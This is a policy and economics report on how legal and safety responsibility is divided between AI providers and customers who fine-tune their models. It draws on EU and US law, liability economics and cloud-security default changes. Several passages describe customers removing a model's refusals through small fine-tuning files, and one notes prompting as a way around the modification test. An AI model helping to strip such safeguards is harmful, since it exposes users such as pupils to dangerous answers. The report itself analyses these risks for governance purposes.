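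*Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on automating compliance with the Act, puts more of the burden on the customer. It argues that a company that fine-tunes a model can become a provider under Article 25, and that the company must document the layers it controls, including the fine-tuning data, but not the original training data, which it has never seen. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a third possibility, in which the original provider and the modifier may both have to comply, but only if the modification is significant enough to make the modifier a provider.

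The legal scholars Hacker and Holweg would instead draw the line by type of modification, in a 2025 proposal summarised in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). They class fine-tuning with minor adjustments as insubstantial, but treat heavier fine-tuning, further RLHF and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial. This would cover a customer who deliberately removed refusals with a small file. It would be harder to apply to a customer who removed them by accident, because the fine-tuning would look minor until someone tested the model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, lists fine-tuners as a separate group of actors, alongside model providers, integrators and deployers.

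A footnote in the guidelines may matter more for hosted services than any of these proposals. In it, the European Commission writes that it must decide case by case whether the original provider or the downstream company is modifying a model. For fine-tuning through an API, an important factor may be who controls the weights, which on OpenAI's platform is OpenAI. If OpenAI counts as the modifier, the tuned model is arguably still OpenAI's. The Commission expects providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life.

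Orrick's reading is therefore strongest for hosted fine-tuning and weakest for downloaded weights, where the developer may not know that a modification took place. Foundry falls between these cases because Microsoft controls the tuned weights, but OpenAI is the original provider and the tutor company chose the data. The footnote mentions only two parties, so it does not resolve this three-party arrangement.

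### When a customer's product is high-risk

Separate rules apply to AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

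Article 25 of the Act sets out three ways another company can become the provider of a high-risk system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026). It can put its own name on the system, make a substantial modification to it, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. None of these depends on how much computing power the company uses.

A company can change a system's purpose without training it. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that accesses a general-purpose system through an API and prompts it to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of what it uses the AI for. The Act's high-risk list also includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so the tutor company could face the full set of duties if its product graded pupils, even if it had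 never fine-tuned the model. It would probably not face them if the product only explained fractions.

A substantial modification is a change to a high-risk system that its provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Suppose a school buys a grading tutor that has passed its assessment, then fine-tunes it on local essays. If this makes the grading less accurate for some pupils, the school may have become the provider. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the school would not have become the provider if the tutor company had planned for such retraining. Schnurr describes this planning as a strategic choice for the original provider, because the more future changes its first assessment covers, the fewer assessments its customers have to repeat.

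This test is much more sensitive to safety than the compute threshold. Schnurr recommends that official guidance list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including fine-tuning on different data, reconfiguring filters and replacing guardrails. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank project that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which have an interest in how these duties are divided. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when the paper came out in June 2026.

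*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a business could also try to avoid the test by steering a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then arguing that it had not substantially modified the model. The effect on users might be the same. Schnurr's list would cover some of these cases, since it includes system prompt changes that unlock new capabilities.

Companies that build on general-purpose products also have difficulty applying the definition of a substantial modification. The definition compares the changed system with one that has already had a conformity assessment, which general-purpose systems usually lack.

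### What the first provider still owes

When a customer takes over as the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider is no longer considered the provider of that system but must help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, made this duty more specific. The original provider must hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

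This would give the school in the example much of what customers of fine-tuning services now lack. A known failure mode might be that the model tends to stop refusing dangerous requests after training on narrow data. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

A second duty cannot be avoided in this way. Anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for use in a high-risk system must have a written agreement with that system's provider, setting out the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. If the tutor graded pupils, its maker would therefore need an agreement covering Foundry's fine-tuning service. The maker could ask for detailed results from the release check, but the Act does not guarantee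 that it would get them.

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, also postponed these rules. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

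One new rule in the Omnibus does require safeguards. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). It covers systems built for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

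For systems not built for this purpose, the ban applies only if they can produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification". The Omnibus does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would count. A customer might remove an image model's safeguards with a small file and an hour of training, which takes little work but does change the weights. If this counts as significant modification, the developer is not responsible for guarding against it. Otherwise, the developer may need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or controls on who can fine-tune the model.

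The customer's position is clearer. A customer that sells a product based on the tuned model is the provider of that product and must have adequate safeguards of its own. The Omnibus also sets a higher standard for providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web platform. They may need to look for misuse and act on reports of it.

### Product liability

The AI Act is mostly enforced by regulators. Someone injured by an AI product is more likely to rely on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The harm can include medically recognised psychological injury, so a pupil who became ill after following the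 tutor's dieting advice might have a claim. The manufacturer would probably respond that the directive's preamble excludes information as such from the meaning of "product", and courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's advice is information or the working of software.

A company becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals could meet this definition even if it took little computing.

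The words "outside the original manufacturer's control" matter for hosted services. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out or authorises it. OpenAI does both when it sells fine-tuning on its own platform, so it would struggle to argue that the customer was solely responsible for a dangerous tuned model. A developer of open weights might also have authorised modification through its licence, but it has a stronger argument that it had no control over what followed.

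The customer has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the customer's modification did not affect. This defence works well for a company that repaints a car with faulty brakes, but badly for one that fine-tunes a model, because fine-tuning changes the behaviour of the whole model. The customer may have to show that the original model would have given the same bad answer. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies must settle between themselves how to divide it.

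### The United States

At the end of 2025, the United States had no general federal law on AI models and no federal equivalent of the EU's rules on downstream modifiers. States had begun to write their own AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those that conflicted with federal policy.

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is unusual in covering fine-tuning directly. It requires developers of generative AI for public use to publish a summary of their training data. A company counts as a developer if it substantially modifies a system, which includes fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The law has no compute threshold, so a fine-tuned AI tutor sold to the public in California might be covered. But the law is about disclosing data, so a company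 could comply fully without testing whether its model still refuses harmful requests.

The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on the same day, does address safety, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish information about catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but the law does not require testing each customer's version. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set an explicit threshold for anyone modifying a model, at 3×10²⁵ operations and $10 million of computing. Ordinary fine-tuning customers would have been far below that threshold too.

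Since January 2026, a third California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in lawsuits by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not determine how much blame each company bears.

Courts have mostly had to apply older rules. Under the general American approach to product liability, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claim against Google go ahead on the theory that it had supplied a component and helped to integrate it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested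 the allegations.

Employment law is another way to sue the upstream company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening software. Both rulings came early in their cases, and neither concerned a customer who had fine-tuned someone else's model. But they show that a supplier may have to defend a lawsuit even if another company dealt with the public. A fine-tuning service that trains, tests and runs the model for the customer is more exposed to such claims than a developer that only offers its weights for download.

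## Economic models of who should take precautions

A rule about who pays for harm also affects who tries to prevent it. Economists and legal scholars have long modelled this effect for accidents in general, and since 2023 a few researchers have modelled it for fine-tuned AI. The general models support turning on the provider's cheap checks for every customer and leaving expensive tests to customers whose products could do serious damage. In one of the newer models, a weak safety rule aimed only at customers can make the finished product less safe.

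### The least-cost avoider

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law, besides doing justice, should keep the total cost of accidents as low as possible. That total includes the harm itself, the cost of preventing it, and the cost of insurance and administration, as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in an encyclopedia article on liability. If *x* is the level of care, *c(x)* its cost and *d(x)* the harm to expect at that level, the simplest version of the aim is to minimise

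$$c(x) + d(x)$$

Care should increase until another dollar spent on it prevents only a dollar of expected harm. The American judge Learned Hand had already suggested a similar test for negligence, under which people are careless if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident times the size of the loss (PL). If the precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, P should be the reduction in probability.

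Courts find it very hard to work out the efficient level of care. As an alternative to Hand's test, *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes looking for the "cheapest cost avoider", or least-cost avoider. This is the party better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. That party pays for the harm and decides for itself how much care is worthwhile.

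Assigning responsibility to one party works only if that party can learn about the risk, can do something about it, and has to pay for all the harm. A tutoring company with $100,000 in assets, for example, has little financial reason to take more care to prevent a $1 million accident than a $100,000 one, since either would bankrupt it.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that researchers looking for the least-cost avoider in AI tend to pick the developer. The choice is harder for fine-tuning because the provider and the customer can each prevent some failures that the other would miss.

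### When both parties can take precautions

Suppose there is a 4% chance that the tutor gives a dangerous answer, which would cause $1,000,000 of harm. The provider can run a $50 check that cuts the chance to 1%. The customer can run a $5,000 test, using questions its pupils might ask, that cuts it to 1.5%. If both act, the chance falls to 0.4%. These figures are illustrative.

The total expected cost is the cost of the precautions plus the remaining chance of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. The last column shows this total for a less sensitive product, where a bad answer would cost only $10,000.

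| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of harm | Total if harm is $1,000,000 | Total if harm is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 4% | $40,000 | $400 |
| Provider's check only | $50 | 1% | $10,050 | $150 |
| Customer's test only | $5,000 | 1.5% | $20,000 | $5,150 |
| Both | $5,050 | 0.4% | $9,050 | $5,090 |

If only one party could act, it should be the provider, whether the stakes are high or low. But when the stakes are high, it is cheapest for both to act, and a rule that places the duty on a single least-cost avoider would not produce that result. When the stakes are low, the customer's test costs far more than the harm it prevents. Cheap checks should therefore be part of the default, and customer testing should depend on the stakes.

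The value of each precaution depends on whether the other is in place. Without the provider's check, the customer's test reduces the chance of harm by 2.5 percentage points and is worth its cost if the potential harm exceeds $200,000. With the check in place, the test reduces the chance by only 0.6 points, so the potential harm must exceed about $833,000 to justify the cost. A customer whose potential harm falls between these figures can reasonably skip the test only if the provider's check works as well as the customer believes.

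The example also assumes that the two tests mostly catch different failures. If the customer's test caught only failures that the provider's test had already found, it would add nothing, even if it caught many. So a customer gains more by testing what the provider is unlikely to think of than by repeating a standard list of harmful requests.

The table leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting harmless models. If the provider's check blocked 5% of harmless models, and each mistake cost the customer $5,000 in extra work, this would add an average of $250 per model. The total for the low-stakes product with the check would rise from $150 to $400, no better than having no check. The check would still be well worth having for the high-stakes product.

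### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when one party can skip a precaution without others noticing, and others bear some of the resulting loss. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) calls this a "hidden-action incentive wedge" and credits the economist Bengt Holmström's 1982 work on teams with formalising it. Fine-tuning creates the problem on both sides, because the provider cannot see how thoroughly the tutor company tests its model before deployment, and the company cannot see how strict the provider's release check is.

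In the high-stakes example, the customer's $5,000 test prevents $6,000 of expected harm once the provider's check is in place. If the customer had to pay for only half of any harm, testing would save it $3,000, so it would skip the test. It would have a financial reason to test only if it bore more than 83% of the loss. For the provider, bearing 1% of the loss would be enough to justify its $50 check. Assigning 90% of the loss to the customer and 10% to the provider would therefore give both enough reason to act.

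This works only because the provider's check is cheap. If it cost $5,000, it would still be best for both parties to act, but the provider would need to bear at least 45% of the loss to have enough reason to do so, and the customer would still need to bear 83%. These shares total more than 100%, so no division of a single loss would motivate both. A court could instead hold each party to a standard of care and make whoever fell short pay in full. The court would need to be able to tell who was careful, which the legal economist Steven Shavell assumes for simplicity in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*. Detailed records of release checks and customer tests would make that assumption more realistic.

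Leaving one party with no liability is risky. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to AI and warns that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party not exposed to the loss tends to invest too little in preventing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that deploy AI. A company that bears only a fraction of the harm it causes checks its system less than would be best for society, and the amount of checking approaches zero as that fraction does.

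The tutor company may have stronger reasons to be careful than these calculations suggest, since it could lose schools' trust as well as a lawsuit. But most of the harm would fall on pupils, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that moral hazard is typically worse when an accident hurts other people, because someone who might be hurt has a reason to take care even when fully insured.

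A standard of care also does not discourage people from doing a harmful activity too often, or from doing one that they should not do at all. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity that is worth 100 to the person doing it, requires precautions that cost 80, and still causes 30 of harm to others. A person who takes the precautions does not have to pay for the harm, so they keep a profit of 20, although society loses 10. Likewise, a customer could test its product as thoroughly as could reasonably be expected and still sell something that does more harm than good.

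### Bargaining over a fine-tuned model

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models fine-tuning as a deal between a "generalist" (roughly the provider), who builds a general-purpose model, and a "domain specialist" (roughly the customer), who adapts it for a particular market. They first agree how to share the revenue from the finished product. The generalist then pays to bring the model to a certain level of performance, and the specialist either pays to improve it further or sells it unchanged.

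If δ is the generalist's share of revenue, α₀ the performance it achieves and α₁ the final performance, the two profits are

$$U_G = \delta\, r(\alpha_1) - \phi_0(\alpha_0), \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\, r(\alpha_1) - \phi_1(\alpha_1;\alpha_0)$$

where *r* is the total revenue and the φ terms are each company's costs. In one example, the generalist gets 80% of the revenue and brings the model to a performance of 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If revenue is also 25, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, before costs.

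For a broad class of costs and revenues, the companies can find a deal in which both contribute and neither could earn more without the other earning less. They may share revenue even if one has much higher costs. This result depends on the specialist's power to walk away, which would leave the generalist with nothing if there is only one specialist. With many specialists, each contributes, free-rides by selling the model unimproved, or abstains from the deal.

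A small customer of a real service has much less power than the customer in the economic model. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that AI services give at least their smaller customers standard contracts and charge them by use. Microsoft would lose little if the tutor company left Foundry. The economic model also has no regulator and covers only performance, so it cannot show how the parties would divide safety work.

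### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator to this game. The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The companies then agree how to share revenue, the generalist invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, β₁, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds:

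$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Here β₀ is the safety of the generalist's model. Suppose *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the customer alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the product's existing level. The provider can then stop investing in safety altogether, because the customer has to reach 0.49 by itself to stay in business. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, the customer's falls to about 0.005, and safety drops to 0.49.

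That drop is tiny, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. With a minimum of 0.38, the provider still does better by investing nothing, and the product ends up at 0.38, about a quarter less safe than with no rule. In this example, every minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs like these, some weak rule on the customer will backfire however the companies share revenue, unless one of them takes it all. A rule cannot backfire if its minimum is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached without it.

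Regulating both companies can work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the customer must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not rely on an informal promise, because the customer would earn more by cutting back its share of the work at the last moment. Regulation acts as a commitment device by preventing this.

In the model, the rule for customers backfires only if the provider is confident that they will make up any shortfall. A provider that expected customers to ignore the rule, or to lack the skill to comply, would have less reason to cut its own spending on safety. Customers of hosted fine-tuning may well lack that skill, since they cannot inspect the weights.

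A more serious limitation is that the customer in this model can only add safety, while a real customer can accidentally reduce it by fine-tuning on harmless data. The result is therefore a good reason to be wary of rules that fall on customers alone, but it is of little help in working out how to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusals.

### Competition between customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each customer. The customers add their own safety training and compete to sell their products. In the main version, only customers pay for accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer AI model.

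Tsoy measures safety investment by the number of training examples. If the provider uses *n* examples and a customer uses *k*, the customer's product benefits from the equivalent of

$$k + (n+1)^\rho$$

examples, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less relevant to each customer's task. If ρ were 0.5, for instance, 10,000 examples from the provider would be worth about 100 of a customer's own. That seems a poor bargain for one customer. But the provider's work helps everyone, and 1,000 customers would need 100,000 examples between them to get the same benefit. This is another argument for putting shared protections in the default.

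The provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, because negotiated fees give it only part of the benefit. Its customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately. By contrast, competition generally leads customers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If the provider does more safety training, customers may do less, but the total does not fall.

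For the same reason, a minimum standard for either side never reduces safety in Tsoy's model, although a very strict one could make customers give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper's backfiring result to that paper's simplified costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The order of moves may also matter. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so cutting back on safety would weaken its bargaining position, whereas in the earlier game the companies fix their shares before the provider invests.

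Legislators therefore shouldn't assume that backfiring is the general rule. But Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, leaves out catastrophic risks, and, like Laufer and colleagues, doesn't account for customers whose fine-tuning makes the model less safe.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies policies that affect how much fine-tuning takes place. In its model, a provider sets one price for fine-tuning and another for using the fine-tuned model. Two competing customers choose how much data to train on, see each other's quality, and set their own prices. Consumers then decide what to buy.

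Policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only if computing or data preparation is expensive. When both are cheap, lower prices mean customers gain so little from improving their products that they train on less data, and consumers lose more from the drop in quality than they save. Subsidies for computing, by contrast, are worth their cost only when both are fairly cheap. Policies that strengthen competition on quality always help consumers.

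These results depend on the assumption that each additional unit of training data improves the product by the same amount. Qian and colleagues measure the benefit to consumers from quality and price but leave out harm. A subsidy that looked worthwhile in their model could also encourage fine-tuning that weakens refusals, so a government would have good reason to make the subsidy conditional on a release check.

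### Responsibility by control

Another approach is to assign responsibility to whoever controls each part of the system, as cloud companies do with security duties. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that accountability in AI supply chains should depend on who does what, because holding the wrong company to account defeats the purpose. They draw on European data protection law, under which several companies can be responsible for the same chain of processing. A company can be responsible for a stage it influences even if it never has access to the data, but usually not for earlier or later stages it does not influence.

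This principle doesn't settle who is responsible for fine-tuned weights, which both the provider and the customer have shaped. Each company also has a limited view of the supply chain beyond its immediate partners, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon".

Later work has developed the idea in different ways. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), from a Microsoft-funded project, would consider each party's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and ability to prevent harm. It would still keep primary responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI product as a stack of layers and would make whoever controls a layer liable for its failures. Naming the customer as the owner of the whole product would not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

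The main objection is that providers decide how much they control. Nscale's lack of visibility into training data, for example, is largely its own choice. Cobbe and colleagues themselves observe that providers arrange supply chains to keep control and commercial advantage while minimising their legal accountability. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar concern that companies running AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. If responsibility depended only on the control a provider kept, the provider could escape a duty by removing the feature that let it carry out the duty.

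Responsibility may then fall on whoever is last in the chain. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes how doctors who use AI tools can become "liability sinks", taking the blame for other people's design decisions. A teacher supervising the tutor could end up in the same position.

One answer is to ask what each party could control at a reasonable cost, rather than what it has chosen to control. Reed and colleagues' "preventive capacity" partly does this, and it leads back to the least-cost avoider. Nscale would then need a better reason for not scanning files than that it does not look at them. Its customers' wish for confidentiality might be one, and the calculation should include the value they place on it as well as the cost of running the scan.

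### What the models cannot show without measurements

In the essay that *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises, the economist Mario Rizzo argues that courts should stop looking for the cheaper cost avoider because there is no objective measure of social cost. Rizzo prefers strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless, because it is more predictable.

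This objection is stronger against some conclusions than others. In the high-stakes example, the provider's check would be worth its $50 cost even if it cut the chance of harm by only 0.01 percentage points instead of three, so justifying it doesn't require precise figures unless it rejects many harmless models. The case for the customer's test is much weaker because the test saves only $1,000 overall. If it cost a little over $6,000, or if the two precautions together left a 0.6% chance of harm instead of 0.4%, the customer would do better to rely on the provider.

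None of the models of fine-tuning supplies these figures. They show how companies might respond to a rule if costs and revenues followed certain curves, but the researchers chose those curves partly because they make the equations solvable. Experiments can measure how much a check reduces harmful answers, but not how often real pupils will ask dangerous questions or how much harm a bad answer will do.

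The economic models also barely cover failures that affect many products at once. If 1,000 customers rely on the same release check and it misses a particular kind of dangerous answer, all their products may have the same fault. The expected loss per product might look small, but the provider could face more claims in one year than it can pay. Customers' own tests would reduce this risk if they differed enough from the provider's. To find out, someone would have to run both sets of tests on the same fine-tuned models and count the failures that only one set caught.

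## Cloud security incidents and what changed when defaults changed

After serious breaches, several cloud and software companies replaced a risky default setting with a safer one. Researchers have counted exposed systems before and after some of these changes, a kind of measurement that the economic models of fine-tuning lack. In the four cases below, the customer was formally responsible for the weakness that attackers used, but the provider could have protected all its customers at once. Safer defaults have worked best for new systems. They often leave old ones unchanged, and some customers turn them off.

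### Public storage buckets

Amazon's S3 storage service keeps files in containers called buckets. A new bucket is private, but one mistaken setting can open it to anyone who guesses its name. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) reports that open buckets at Amazon and its rivals have leaked hundreds of millions of medical, voter and customer records. The researchers found an open bucket where a travel agency had left more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports.

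AWS makes customers responsible for deciding who can open their files, so these leaks were formally the customers' fault. Leaving an S3 bucket closed takes no effort, but S3 had more than 100 permissions and actions, and a customer who misunderstood one might not find out until a stranger had copied the files. AWS could guard against the mistake for all customers at once.

AWS made blocking public access the default in stages. In 2018 it added Block Public Access, which overrides any setting that would make a storage bucket public, and turned it on by default for buckets that customers created on its website. Buckets created with scripts or other software did not get the same default until April 2023, as AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) explains. Most applications don't need a public bucket, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, and customers who do need one can remove the block with a single command.

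The change did not apply to existing buckets. AWS's *ACCT.08* tells owners of buckets created before 28 April 2023 to turn on the block themselves.

### Open MongoDB databases

MongoDB is a database program that companies often run on rented cloud servers. Early versions accepted connections from any computer on the internet and did not ask for a password. In 2015, Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* counted nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases that anyone could open, holding 595 terabytes of data. (Shodan is a search engine for devices connected to the internet.)

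Criminals soon automated the theft with software that looked for open databases, copied or deleted the contents, and left a note demanding payment in Bitcoin. In January 2017, the security company Rapid7 found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, and attackers were holding half of them to ransom (*The Ransomware Chronicles*, 2017). Some owners restored their data without securing the databases, and attackers wiped them again.

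A company that installs software on a rented server is responsible for setting it up, and any owner could have fixed this problem by changing a line or two in a configuration file. MongoDB's developers could have fixed it for everyone by changing the unsafe default, but they took more than two years to do so after a user pointed it out in February 2012. The cloud hosts could also have helped, because many customers start from a ready-made copy of a server with software already installed. Rapid7 found that most of the hosts it looked at did not offer copies that were secure by default for such databases.

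A new MongoDB database now accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until its owner turns on network access. The developers first put this setting in a configuration file, which did not reach everyone. In version 3.6, released in late 2017, they built it into the program so that it applied to all distributions, as the company told SecurityWeek. An owner who turned on network access could still leave the database without a password, which is partly why The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) was too optimistic in predicting that accidental exposure "won't be an issue any more".

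### Capital One and the metadata service

In 2019, an attacker copied more than 100 million credit applications that Capital One, an American bank, kept on AWS. Wiz's *Capital One breach* describes two weaknesses behind the theft. A flaw in the bank's web firewall let the attacker send requests through it to AWS's internal metadata service, which gives programs on a server temporary login credentials. The firewall also had much broader permissions than it needed, so its credentials gave the attacker access to private S3 buckets.

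Both weaknesses were Capital One's responsibility. TechTarget reported that the bank and AWS publicly blamed a "firewall misconfiguration". That explanation was accurate but incomplete, because AWS had designed the metadata service to return credentials in response to a very simple request. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden called for improvements to the service.

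In November 2019 AWS introduced IMDSv2, a more secure version of its instance metadata service. It requires a program to obtain a session token before requesting credentials, which an attacker usually can't trick a firewall into doing. But AWS left the old version on, and customers had to turn it off themselves.

For Capital One alone, the easiest precaution was probably to cut the firewall's permissions. But AWS had many other customers with similar undiscovered flaws, and one change to the metadata service could protect them all. The change would have broken older software that relied on the original service, and Datadog's *From detection to enforcement* describes the switch as a lot of work for large organisations such as Slack.

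### Snowflake and compulsory second factors

Snowflake hosts databases for other companies. In 2024, attackers used stolen passwords to log in to customer accounts that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake introduces mandatory multifactor authentication following recent cyberattacks* (2024) reports that the attackers targeted 165 customers, and that 560 million records appeared for sale, which the thieves claimed to have taken from Ticketmaster.

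Snowflake (2024) said it had found no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its own platform had caused the thefts. Customers were responsible for their users' passwords, and a second factor would have stopped most of these logins. But Snowflake did not give customers' administrators a policy for requiring one until July 2024, two months after the breaches came to light (ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA*). Before then, administrators had to persuade each user to enrol or send all logins through a separate sign-on system. Snowflake could have added the policy with much less effort than thousands of customers would need to work around its absence.

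From October 2024, Snowflake required a second factor by default for all human users in new accounts. For old accounts, it promised to block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025. It later revised one step of this plan, according to Snowflake's *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Replaced)*. Snowflake's rule also covered existing customers, whereas AWS and MongoDB left existing systems as they were.

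### Measured effects

Much of the data on these changes comes from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security tools. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covers thousands of organisations, all Datadog customers, which may be more careful than average because they pay for monitoring. The table combines Datadog's figures with two counts of open MongoDB databases, both based on Shodan's data. The later count comes from *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026), published by Flare, which sells monitoring for exposed systems.

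| Change of default | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS blocks public access to all new buckets (April 2023) | Share of S3 buckets open to the public, Datadog | 1.5% (2023) | 1.48% (2024) |
| Microsoft blocks public access in new storage accounts (November 2023) | Share of storage containers open to the public, Datadog | 5% (2023) | 2.6% (2024) |
| AWS offers safer defaults for the metadata service (from late 2022) | Share of servers that accept only IMDSv2, Datadog | 21% (2023) | 32% (2024) |
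| MongoDB accepts only local connections (2017) | Open databases, Shodan and Morag | Nearly 30,000 (2015) | 3,100 (2026) |

Both S3 figures probably come from after AWS changed the default, because Datadog published its 2023 edition in November, seven months after the change. They are therefore not a true before-and-after comparison, and they don't show that the change failed. Many of the remaining public buckets may also be public on purpose. The share of buckets covered by a block rose from 73% to 79% over the same year, so the extra blocks mostly covered buckets that were already private. Those blocks may still prevent future mistakes, which this measure would not show.

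Microsoft changed the default around the time of Datadog's earlier count, and the share of public containers almost halved within a year. The new default can't explain the whole drop, since it applied only to new accounts. If every new container was private and nobody closed an old one, the total number of containers would have had to grow by about 92% to produce the drop. Probably some owners closed old containers, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

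The number of open MongoDB databases fell by about 90% in a decade, even though the program remained popular. Morag found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet, of which only about 1.5% were fully open. The safer default probably explains much of the drop, but not all of it. Ransom attacks destroyed some databases and frightened other owners into securing theirs, and some companies moved to hosted databases. The two counts may also have used different definitions of "open".

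Optional safeguards had a weaker effect. Cable and colleagues studied 2.1 million storage buckets, mostly in 2020, before AWS extended its block to all new buckets. They counted a public bucket as vulnerable if strangers could change or delete its files or alter its permissions. On AWS, the vulnerable share dipped in 2017 and 2018, when the company launched a tool for finding exposed data and published a series of articles about S3 security. It then rose again and was higher still in 2020, even though AWS had introduced Block Public Access in 2018. The vulnerable share on Google's cloud stayed roughly stable. Google partly funded the research. The researchers mention that the rise on AWS might also have occurred because cloud services had become easier for beginners to use.

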